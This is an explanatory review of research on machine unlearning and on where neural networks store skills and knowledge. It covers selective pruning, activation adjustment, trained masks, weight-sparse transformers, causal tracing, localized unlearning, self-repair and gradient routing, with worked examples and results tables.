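A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron produces a number, its activation. Most activations are close to zero most of the time. Pochinkov and Schoots therefore treat zero as the default and assume that a neuron carries information when its activation moves away from zero. They measure a neuron's importance for a dataset in four ways, where z is its activation on one token:

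- frequency, the share of tokens with z > 0
- mean absolute activation, the average of |z|
- root mean square, √(average of z²), which gives more weight to rare, large activations
- standard deviation, √(average of (z − z̄)²), where z̄ is the neuron's average activation, so that a constant activation counts for nothing

The score compares the two datasets:

score = importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε),

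where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest scores go first.

The next table shows invented activations for three neurons on four tokens of code (the forget set) and four tokens of ordinary text. The last four columns give each neuron's score under each measure, leaving out ε.

| Neuron | On code | On text | Frequency | Mean absolute | Root mean square | Standard deviation |
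|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 3, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| B | 5, 3, 5, 3 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.04 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The method is meant to find neurons like A, which is active on code and nearly inactive on text. Under mean absolute activation, however, C is deleted before A, although C is hardly active on either. The score is a ratio and doesn't reflect the size of the activations, so the first deletion may have almost no effect. The order also depends on ε. If ε were 0.1, C's score would fall to 0.9 and C would be deleted last.

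Neuron B is twice as active on code as neuron A, but it has a low score because it is also active on text. If B holds knowledge of programming, selective pruning leaves that knowledge in place for as long as possible. The score also ignores a neuron's outgoing weights, which determine how much its activation affects the rest of the model.

### Which weights go, and in what order

The transformers behind most language models alternate between attention blocks, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Pochinkov and Schoots prune neurons in both but leave the weights that turn tokens into internal representations and back unchanged, to avoid banning particular words.

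A feed-forward block with input x computes

W_out · σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Deleting neuron i sets row i of W_in, entry i of b_in and column i of W_out to zero. This is the basic parameter group described earlier.

In an attention block, the matrix W_v turns each position's input into a list of values. The attention weights then mix the values from different positions, and the matrix W_o sends the result back to the rest of the model. An attention neuron is one entry in the mixed list. Deleting it removes its row of W_v, its bias and its column of W_o, but doesn't change the weights that decide which positions to attend to.

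Pochinkov and Schoots first ran the model on both datasets, using about 100,000 next-token predictions to estimate the activations. They scored every neuron, deleted the highest-scoring 2% and ran the pruned model again to get new scores. They repeated this 50 times, until no neurons were left, and measured accuracy at every step. The method computes no gradients and trains nothing, so all of it ran on one consumer graphics card.

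### How well code separates from text

The main experiments remove programming ability from several families of language models. The forget set is code in various languages from GitHub, and the retain set is the Pile, a large collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is right.

In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model with 6.7 billion weights, pruning feed-forward neurons cut code accuracy by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When the cut in code accuracy reached 80%, the loss on text was 20%. Pruning therefore became less selective as it went on, removing seven points of code accuracy for each point of text accuracy at first, but only three between the 35% and 80% cuts. The decline was fairly smooth, without the sudden collapse one might expect if programming sat in a self-contained module. Neurons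 seem instead to range from mostly-code to mostly-text, with many in between.

The results are similar for perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, roughly as the number of equally likely options. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on general text doubled. The gap between code and text also grew slightly when Pochinkov and Schoots ignored the 50 most common tokens in each dataset. This is a useful check because code is full of brackets and equals signs, and a model could lose much of its code accuracy just by failing to predict them.

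Some skills are easier to separate than others. Image models lost the ability to recognise birds with little effect on other categories, but Python was harder to separate from code in general than code was from text. This would be expected if related skills share neurons. However, the Python files come from the same collection as the other code, and any Python files left in the retain set would make the two skills look more entangled than they are.

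The next table compares feed-forward and attention neurons in four medium-sized models. Galactica is Meta's model for scientific text, Pythia is a research model from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and RoBERTa fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. Each figure is the largest difference over the 50 steps between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in text accuracy.

| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
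|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons are much more selective than attention neurons in OPT and RoBERTa, and somewhat more selective in Galactica. Pochinkov and Schoots describe them as marginally better in Pythia too, but in their figures attention neurons are slightly ahead. Removing whole attention heads worked far worse, producing a difference of 15 to 19 points in a separate comparison after 20 steps, against 35 to 38 for attention neurons. Individual attention neurons may not be natural units either, since one can rotate the values inside a head without changing what the model computes.

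### Toxic comments and image categories

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to make GPT-2 Large write fewer toxic comments, using toxic comments from news sites as the forget set and civil ones as the retain set. They pruned 6.5% of the model's attention neurons and had it write 1,000 comments. The share of toxic comments fell from 3.5% to 0.3%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method that adjusts all the weights had reduced toxicity from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. Selective pruning is thus about as good as a method that needs training, though toxic output was rare to begin with. A model can also write fewer toxic comments without losing its knowledge of insults.

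For image categories, there is a retrained model to compare with. This test used CIFAR-100 and removed either the rocket or the mushroom category. The table gives accuracy on the other categories, accuracy on the removed category, and the share of images from the removed category that an attacker identifies as training data. A low share means that the attack fails, which is the reverse of the membership score used earlier for CIFAR-10. Selective synaptic dampening, a method by Foster and colleagues, shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the rest of the data.

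| Method | Rocket: others / deleted / identified | Mushroom: others / deleted / identified |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8 / 93.9 / 98.6 | 89.8 / 94.7 / 92.8 |
| Retrained model | 90.1 / 0.0 / 3.2 | 90.0 / 0.0 / 0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.5 / 60.1 / 1.2 | 85.3 / 70.8 / 0.8 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 88.9 / 0.0 / 0.8 | 88.6 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Selective pruning | 89.4 / 0.0 / 3.8 | 89.5 / 3.0 / 2.8 |

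On rockets, selective pruning scores within a point of the retrained model on all three measures, and on mushrooms it keeps more accuracy on the other categories than any competing method.

These results are still weaker evidence about storage than they look, since the pruned network may have just stopped using the label. The membership attack doesn't rule this out, because it can identify few training images even when a network still recognises the class. The fine-tuned network still recognises 60% of the rockets, but the attack identifies only 1.2% of them as training images, fewer than for the retrained model.

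### Does dropout make neurons specialise?

Pochinkov and Schoots noticed that Pythia, the language model in their study whose skills were hardest to separate, was also the only one trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which prevents the network from relying too much on any one of them. They had expected dropout to make neurons more redundant and skills harder to separate, but they found the opposite. They suggest that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task, perhaps by discouraging superposition, in which a network represents many concepts with overlapping groups of neurons.

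The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a few model families, only one of which lacks dropout, and they also differ in other ways. OPT uses a different nonlinear function from the rest, and Galactica has no bias terms. Neither difference can be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa matches Pythia on both and still has more selective feed-forward neurons. But RoBERTa was trained on a different task and is a quarter of Pythia's size. The training data differ too, since EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile with its code included, so the retain set comes from text that Pythia predicts unusually well.

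The attention results also fit poorly with the dropout explanation. Pythia, which was trained without dropout, has the most selective attention neurons of the four models, so its neurons are not all general-purpose. Pochinkov and Schoots say that OPT and Galactica had dropout in their feed-forward layers, and propose adding it to attention neurons to get the same benefit there. That would explain the feed-forward results, but not why models with dropout have less selective attention neurons than a model without it. Their list of model settings gives one dropout rate per model and doesn't specify which units it affected.

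A better experiment would be to train the same architecture twice on the same data, once with dropout on the feed-forward neurons and once without, and then prune both models. This wouldn't take much computation with models of a hundred million weights.

### What the controls show about interaction

Two comparisons in the appendices bear on whether neurons act independently.

Pochinkov and Schoots pruned OPT-1.3B both iteratively, recomputing the scores as they went, and in one shot, using the intact model's scores for every level of pruning. One reason to recompute them is self-repair, in which other components compensate for a deleted one. At low levels of pruning, however, one-shot selection did slightly better, by little more than statistical error. The original scores apparently stay useful early in pruning, much as Le Cun and colleagues' additive prediction held for the first 30% of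 parameters removed.

At high levels of pruning in the one-shot version, deleting more neurons sometimes improved accuracy on code, so some of the additional neurons must have been harming code predictions by that point. Perhaps they became harmful only after their partners were deleted, which would be functional interaction. But they might have been slightly harmful from the start. The experiment didn't delete those neurons from the intact model, so we can't tell which is true.

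Recomputing the scores also misses interactions between neurons in the same feed-forward block. These neurons all read the same input, so deleting one leaves the activations of the others unchanged. Suppose either of two such neurons is enough on its own to produce the right output. After one is deleted, the other becomes indispensable, but its activation, and therefore its score, stays the same. Only neurons in later blocks, whose input has changed, can receive a new score.

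The second comparison is with random pruning, for which Pochinkov and Schoots also reversed the task, trying to make the model forget general text and keep code. Random pruning's best result differed between the two directions, which suggests that any damage hurts one kind of text more than the other. This difference could therefore explain some of the selectivity in the table of four models. The fairer measure is how much selective pruning outperforms random pruning on the same task. In the reversed task, some ways of choosing attention neurons did worse than random, and feed-forward pruning by mean absolute activation was no longer the best method. A neuron's activity is evidently an unreliable guide to its effect, at least in attention blocks.

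Random pruning doesn't test interaction directly, because it doesn't compare joint removal with separate removals. Su and colleagues made that comparison for whole layers, but the work on selective pruning includes no such comparison for neurons.

### Needed for a skill, or storing it

If deleting a few neurons really does ruin a model's performance on code while leaving its performance on prose almost intact, then the model depends on those neurons for code. This doesn't show that the neurons store its knowledge of programming.

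A simple network shows why. Let one neuron s take the value 1 when the input is code and 0 otherwise, and let k stand for everything the model has learned about programming, spread over thousands of other weights. The model's contribution to predicting code is s × k. Deleting s reduces this to zero and doesn't affect prose, where s was already zero. This removal would score perfectly on every measure in the experiments above, but all of k is still in the model, and anything that switches s back on will restore the ability to predict code.

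Selective pruning is especially likely to find neurons like s, because it selects neurons that are active on code but not on text, which is how a code detector behaves. The weights that make up k might score low, because a model could use the same knowledge of logic, arithmetic or English words for both code and text.

Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether their pruning removes the model's understanding of programming or only its ability to handle prompts formatted like code. They hypothesise that pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it, but they did not test how much further training would bring the skill back, because of the computation required.

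The inference also fails in the other direction, since a neuron whose deletion has no effect may still store part of the skill if another neuron stores the same thing. Evidence that the selected neurons hold the knowledge would have to include a sufficiency test, which keeps those neurons, removes everything else and checks that the skill survives. The reversed task, removing text neurons while trying to keep code, comes closer to this test, but it leaves in place every neuron that the score doesn't assign to text.

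### Changing activations instead of deleting neurons

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, present the strongest challenge to selective pruning's premise that skills sit in separable neurons. They examined neurons in a small language model as it solved school mathematics problems and wrote Python. Two neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords and operators were also active on numbers. Li and colleagues conclude that neurons have several functions, and that deleting them to remove one skill will damage others.

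They therefore propose Neuron Adjust, which leaves the weights alone and changes a neuron's value while the model is running. It first fits two bell curves to the values the neuron takes before its nonlinear function, one for the forget skill (mean μ_f, standard deviation σ_f) and one for the retain skill (μ_r, σ_r). When a new value v arrives, the method calculates how likely v is under each curve. If the retain curve fits better, nothing happens. If the forget curve fits better, the method will probably replace v with

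μ_r − σ_r (v − μ_f)/σ_f.

The new value is as many standard deviations from the retain average as v was from the forget average, but on the opposite side. For a hypothetical neuron with μ_f = 3, μ_r = 0 and both standard deviations equal to 1, a value of 4 becomes −1. The probability of making the change is the forget likelihood divided by the sum of the forget and retain likelihoods, which is over 99.9% in this example. Li and colleagues apply this only to the neurons whose averages differ most, which were 0.5% to 3% of neurons in the tests on mathematics and code.

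They compared the method with selective pruning on four models, the largest with 70 billion weights. Selective pruning could remove mathematics and keep code. It failed completely at removing code and keeping mathematics, and the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their feed-forward neurons (46 of about 459,000 in Llama-3-8B). Li and colleagues think this happens because code and mathematics share neurons.

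It is at least as plausible that the pruning removed a few neurons that every skill depends on. Pochinkov and Schoots had seen a similar collapse in Llama 2. Removing 0.5% of its feed-forward and 0.5% of its attention neurons lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, only from 33.6% to 33.0%. Removing another 0.5% of each lowered the score to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000. Pruning attention neurons alone did not cause this. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that a few "critical neurons" have very large activations that affect how the model rescales its internal signals. If so, deleting them would ruin any skill, and a collapse into nonsense is poor evidence that code and mathematics in particular share neurons. Repeating the comparison while protecting the few neurons with the largest activations would help to distinguish the two explanations.

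Experiments with seven human languages give better evidence that skills share neurons, because the models kept working. Neuron Adjust removed English, Spanish or Hindi from Llama-3-8B with fairly little damage to other languages. When it removed German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, performance in at least one other language dropped sharply.

Li and colleagues' second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in a feed-forward layer together. For each neuron, it defines a range around the average activation on the forget skill. If every neuron falls within its range, the program stops the model and returns an invalid-query message. With ranges of 15 to 20 standard deviations in the last layer of Llama-3-8B, all the mathematics problems fell inside and all the Python problems outside. For most skills, the method lowered performance on the forget skill by more than 80% and on other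 tasks by less than 10%.

This method only filters queries and removes no knowledge from the model, but its result is more useful as evidence about where skills are stored. Two skills can produce clearly different patterns of activity even if many individual neurons take part in both, so skills might be separable in combinations of neurons but not neuron by neuron. The result doesn't prove this, because a query falls outside as soon as one neuron leaves its range. The separation could therefore depend on a few unusual neurons.

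### Training the mask

All the methods so far score neurons one at a time. In *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce NeuMuter, which trains a mask for all the feed-forward neurons together. They also have a different aim, which is to make a model forget particular passages it memorised, without access to the rest of its training data.

The model's weights stay frozen. Each feed-forward neuron gets a multiplier between 0 and 1, and training adjusts these multipliers to achieve three things at once:

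- a high loss on the passages to be forgotten
- unchanged predictions on slightly altered copies of those passages
- as few reduced multipliers as possible

Another language model makes the altered copies by replacing some of the words, which keeps the grammar and general style of the originals but changes the specific content. Neurons that serve grammar and other general purposes affect both versions, so the second requirement protects them. NeuMuter then keeps the reduced multipliers for the selected neurons, about 1% of the total, and resets the others to 1. It mostly weakens neurons instead of deleting them because Hou and colleagues expect even the selected neurons to have other uses.

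Training the multipliers jointly accounts for their interactions, since the loss always reflects their combined effect. In GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion weights, NeuMuter greatly reduced memorisation and lowered average accuracy on language tasks by between 0.1 and 0.4 points. A rival method, which scored feed-forward neurons by their gradients and deleted the top ones, did far more damage. On the TOFU benchmark, which tests whether a model can forget facts about invented authors, NeuMuter came closer to the retrained model than the other methods did.

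Hou and colleagues' experiment shows that adjusting one neuron in a hundred is enough to disrupt recall of memorised data. This is weaker than their conclusion that the data occupies only about that share of neurons. One of their requirements also pushes the number of neurons down, which partly explains why it is small. They searched only the feed-forward blocks, assuming these hold most of the memories, and acknowledge that attention may contribute.

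Their layer-by-layer results suggest that the mask is an unreliable guide to where memorised information is stored. It selected more neurons in the early layers than in the later ones. But in the model with 1.3 billion weights, applying only the part of the mask for the first ten layers reduced memorisation by about 2%, while the part for later layers reduced it by 55%. Many of the selected neurons therefore contributed almost nothing to the forgetting. Restricting the mask to eight of the layers worked as well as masking all of them.

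LLM-Eraser (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also uses the forget set to choose what to prune in a language model, but scores weights by gradients. Tai, Zheng and Yeh (2026) explain in *PruneForget* that the unlearning loss measures how far the model's predictions on the forget set are from uniform, where every answer is equally likely. The gradient of this loss shows which weights would most affect the predictions if they changed slightly. It comes closer to measuring a neuron's effect than activity does, because it includes the neuron's outgoing connections. But like the pruning formulas discussed earlier, it is reliable only for small changes.

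Tai and colleagues applied LLM-Eraser directly to image classifiers and found that it performed poorly. One of their tests removed random images from CIFAR-10. The influence of such images, unlike a body of knowledge, may have no particular location in the network, so the poor result is weak evidence about whether the method locates knowledge in language models.

### Training a model to be separable

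Methods that search a trained model can only find the separation that ordinary training happened to produce. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training itself. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

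Here the share of nonzero weights gradually shrinks during the first half of training, so the model has to organise its knowledge under the sparsity constraint from early on. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a dense network learned the task before it was pruned.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They trained a mask over neurons and similar small units, rewarding both accuracy and small size. They set deleted units to their average activation instead of zero, so later parts of the model still received a typical signal. The resulting circuits had about 16 times fewer connections than those in a dense model with the same overall loss.

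They also ran both tests that the argument about storage requires. Removing everything except the circuit preserved performance on the task, while removing only the circuit severely damaged it. A code detector like s would fail the first test, because it can't produce the right answer without k.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the string.

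Another circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The unpruned model did make these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence that they understood the mechanism than any deletion could be.

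For unlearning, a circuit also has to be exclusive to the skill. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the circuit uses only nine. The other 32 presumably serve other functions, which deleting these components would damage. For bracket counting, six components have 283 connections in total. Gao and colleagues say that in more complex tasks, concepts are still spread across units that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. They show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for its task, but they don't report how much removing it harms the other 19 tasks.

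Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be as efficient. So the result shows that training can make skills easier to separate, which is the general idea behind the dropout hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the models people want to edit are built this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the contrast between sparse and dense models at the level of single weights. In sparse models, including the coding model from Gao and colleagues, a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually. The same method finds far fewer such weights in dense models, including a small Pythia.

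## The view that knowledge is spread out and shared

Selective pruning and trained masks both change only selected neurons. Sceptics doubt that the choice of neurons matters much, for two reasons. First, changing any of many different sets of weights may remove a piece of knowledge equally well. Second, the damage from unlearning may depend mostly on how much the knowledge to be forgotten overlaps with the knowledge to be kept, and much less on where either is stored.

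Evidence that knowledge is spread across many neurons doesn't show that those neurons are shared with other knowledge, nor does evidence of sharing show that knowledge is spread out. A network could store its biology in a thousand neurons that do nothing else, and pruning them all would remove the biology without harming other knowledge. It could also store a piece of biology in a single neuron that its knowledge of history depends on, in which case pruning that neuron would damage both.

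### Editing a fact away from where it seems to be

Doubts about location first arose in model editing, which tries to change a single fact in a language model. A well-known editing method, ROME, rewrites one weight matrix in one feed-forward block. Its inventors chose the block by causal tracing, a localization method. For a prompt about which city the Space Needle is in, causal tracing works like this:

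1. Run the model normally and record its internal representations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the words "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded output of a few neighbouring layers at one position in the text.
4. Measure how much of the probability returns.

The more it returns, the more information about the fact those layers carried. If the fact is stored there, editing those layers should work best.

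In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already got right. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

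The edits succeeded so often that there was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% is probably due mostly to the poor results at that one layer. But the high scores are also the best evidence for the sceptics, because they mean an edit works at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

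They also tried erasing facts by lowering the probability of the true answer, along with three other variants of the task and three more editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

Causal tracing may be right about where information is even when edits work at other layers. Tracing finds where a fact passes through the model during a run, while an edit's success depends on where a change can override the fact. If a fact passes through ten layers on its way to the output, an edit might override it at any of them, or at an earlier or later layer.

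Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how a location can seem more important than it is. They studied a method that makes a language model more truthful by adding fixed vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen because their activity best distinguishes true answers from false ones. With these vectors, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the chosen set. They also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits each worked as well as training all the heads together, though none of the five heads had stood out for distinguishing true answers from false ones.

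The chosen heads therefore had an advantage only when the edit was crude. Pruning is a very crude edit because it can only set weights to zero, so location could matter more for pruning than for methods that can give weights any value.

Some experiments do find that location helps. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) removes knowledge of particular identities from models that handle both images and text. It reports that updating the feed-forward layers with the largest causal effects caused substantial forgetting with little other damage. Updating middle-ranked layers caused too little forgetting, and updating random or bottom-ranked layers caused forgetting only by ruining the rest of the model's performance. The attention layers also had a strong peak in causal tracing, but updating them barely reduced the target knowledge. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position and uses evidence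 about location as one input when choosing which weights to update.

### Does updating the right weights help a model forget?

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, brought the same question to unlearning. They studied localized unlearning, which first finds the weights that seem to store the forget knowledge and then trains only those weights to forget. Their unit was the value vector, meaning the outgoing weights of one feed-forward neuron. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum

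m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …,

where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is its value vector. On a common theory, the activations look up a fact and the value vectors hold its content.

The forget set was a tenth of the TOFU questions about invented authors, and the models were Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B. Lee and colleagues compared three ways of choosing value vectors:

- Activations scores each value vector by its length times the size of the neuron's activation on the forget set.
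- MemFlex looks for large gradients on the forget set that point in a different direction from the gradients on the retain set.
- WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with the retain set.

In each case they applied the unlearning method NPO to the top 10% of value vectors and compared the results with applying it to a random 10%.

A method can look good by forgetting a lot or by preserving a lot, so they used two scores that combine both. The first builds on extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer the model needs to see before it can complete the rest. If it can finish a ten-word answer after three words, the extraction strength is 0.7. They mixed the original and unlearned weights in different proportions to trace a curve of forgetting against retention, and the area under this curve is the trade-off score.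 The second score is TOFU's forget quality at the point where general usefulness has fallen to 95% of its original level. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, so values closer to zero are better.

| Value vectors updated | Llama trade-off | Llama forget quality | OLMo trade-off | OLMo forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
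| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random selection has the best result in every column, though a few of the gaps are no larger than the variation between random selections. Lee and colleagues had to adapt MemFlex and WAGLE to score value vectors, which could have put those methods at a disadvantage, so they also ran WAGLE in its original form, which scores individual weights. It still did worse than random selection on both measures. But that version updates 80% of the weights, so a random choice of the same size would include about four fifths of the weights WAGLE selects. In two other checks on Llama, one with 5% of the value vectors and one with a different unlearning method, WAGLE had a slightly better trade-off score than random selection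 but a worse forget quality.

These results might only mean that current localization methods are bad at finding the right weights. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues built models in which they knew where the forget knowledge had gone:

1. They trained a model on the retain set alone. This is the retrained model.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and trained only those on the forget set, with all other weights frozen.
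3. They made the resulting model forget by updating either the same 10% (the right region) or a different random 10% (the wrong region).

They did this with NPO and three other methods. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that concentrates on words the model predicts confidently. DPO trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know", and RMU pushes its internal representations of the forget examples towards a random direction. Each cell gives the result for the right region and then the wrong one, averaged over five runs.

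| Method | Llama trade-off | Llama forget quality | OLMo trade-off | OLMo forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 / 0.586 | −10.00 / −10.33 | 0.605 / 0.609 | −13.77 / −13.88 |
| NPO | 0.619 / 0.625 | −8.56 / −9.45 | 0.639 / 0.638 | −14.33 / −14.19 |
| DPO | 0.492 / 0.497 | −13.60 / −13.26 | 0.568 / 0.561 | −13.52 / −13.62 |
| RMU | 0.502 / 0.506 | −13.64 / −13.75 | 0.439 / 0.437 | −13.62 / −12.95 |

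The right region did better than the wrong one in nine of the 16 comparisons, about the number expected by chance, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. Five runs are too few to detect a tiny advantage but enough to detect a large one. A test on synthetic personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, gave trade-off scores of 0.482 for the right region and 0.473 for the wrong one (p = 0.44).

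Lee and colleagues conclude that no single region is responsible for the knowledge, in the sense of being a region that an unlearning method must update. Updating any one of many different sets of weights is enough.

### Why the wrong weights can work

The sum m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ shows how this is possible. Suppose training on the forget set added d to v₁, and both neurons have an activation of 1 when the model reads the forget question. Subtracting d from v₂ then restores the output the block would have had without the forget set, but the added information is still in v₁. A prompt that activates only the first neuron would bring it back, and a prompt that activates only the second would add an unwanted −d to the block's output.

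With only two neurons, these side effects would be hard to avoid. But 10% of the value vectors in Llama is about 46,000, so training has many ways to cancel the forget knowledge on the forget set while changing little on the retain set. Using a region this large also only weakly tests whether knowledge is stored in a small part of the network.

Returning the right region's value vectors to their earlier values would produce exactly the retrained model, which no change to the wrong region could do. The experiment never used this advantage. The unlearning methods can't find this solution because they use only the model's outputs or its representations of the forget examples. Even the best forget quality in the table, −8.56, corresponds to a p-value well below 0.001, so the test still easily distinguishes that model from the retrained one.

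Lee and colleagues foresaw part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on Llama with more direct guidance, training the output of every feed-forward block to match the retrained model's. The three wrong regions they tried matched these outputs about as well as the right one. This is better evidence that different weights can produce the same behaviour, but it still doesn't show that the original information has gone. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues did find an advantage for the true location in their own models, where even a simple method erased knowledge strongly when it targeted the right weights (*LACUNA*, 2026).

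Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that models do not normally learn with 90% of their value vectors, and everything else, frozen. They left 10% of the value vectors trainable partly because the model could then learn the forget set about as well as when all the weights were trained. They looked only at feed-forward blocks, so the experiment did not test for knowledge stored in attention.

### Two neurons that back each other up

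Localization can also fail because of self-repair, in which other components take over a removed component's work without any further training.

A small example needs two neurons, A in an earlier block and B in a later one. Both receive a signal u, which is 1 when the model should give a certain answer. Neuron A passes the signal on, and neuron B supplies whatever A has failed to supply:

A = u, B = max(0, u − A), output = A + B.

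| Removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network keeps the answer if either neuron A or neuron B is removed, but loses it if both are, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Scoring neurons by activity would also miss B, which is inactive in the intact network. The gradient for B's outgoing weight is proportional to B's activation, so it is zero too. A pruning method that uses either score would leave B in place, but scoring the neurons again after deleting A would reveal it.

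McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a language model with seven billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and removed one layer's contribution at a time by replacing its output with the same layer's output for a different prompt. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't explain why it coped with missing parts.

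Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several families of models self-repair on ordinary text after a single attention head is removed. They measured this by comparing the head's own contribution with the total effect of removing it. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the remaining 0.3. The amount varies greatly from one word to the next, and sometimes the model does better without the head.

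Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than backup knowledge. Before producing its output, a language model divides its internal signal by a measure of the signal's size. Removing a head usually makes the signal smaller, so the division enlarges what remains, including other evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. Setting a head's output to zero, as pruning does, can change the scaling especially strongly.

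Another part may come from corrections that are no longer needed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. This happens even when nothing has been removed, and the strength of the correction depends on the previous layer's output. Removing a layer therefore also weakens the next layer's correction, which would look like repair.

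Self-repair is good evidence that the damage from deleting one component can badly understate what that component was doing, but it's weaker evidence that networks store knowledge more than once. In the example above, both neurons read the same signal u from earlier in the network, so there are two routes to the output but perhaps only one copy of the knowledge. The same could be true of the attention layers McGrath and colleagues removed, because attention moves information between positions and may deliver facts that earlier layers supplied.

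### Teaching a network where to put a topic

Testing whether sharing determines the damage requires networks that share more or less, and ordinary training gives no control over this. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to influence it. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example, so that the user decides which examples change which parts of the network. In its simplest form,

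change in weight i = −η × m_i(x) × g_i(x),

where η is the learning rate, g_i(x) is the gradient of the loss for weight i on example x, and m_i(x) is the mask. If m_i(x) is 1, the weight learns from the example as usual. If it is 0, the weight ignores the example. The model still uses all its weights to make the prediction, and the mask affects only what it learns afterwards.

Cloud and colleagues mask the gradients as they pass backwards through the outputs of chosen layers. In their largest test, they trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology to 80 feed-forward neurons in each of the first eight layers. When they deleted those neurons, the loss rose by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on general educational text, so deletion alone did more damage to the knowledge they wanted to keep. The damage was greater on biology only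 after they had trained the model on general text for 32 steps. Even after they then trained it on two of the biology texts, its loss stayed 0.18 above the original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on general text.

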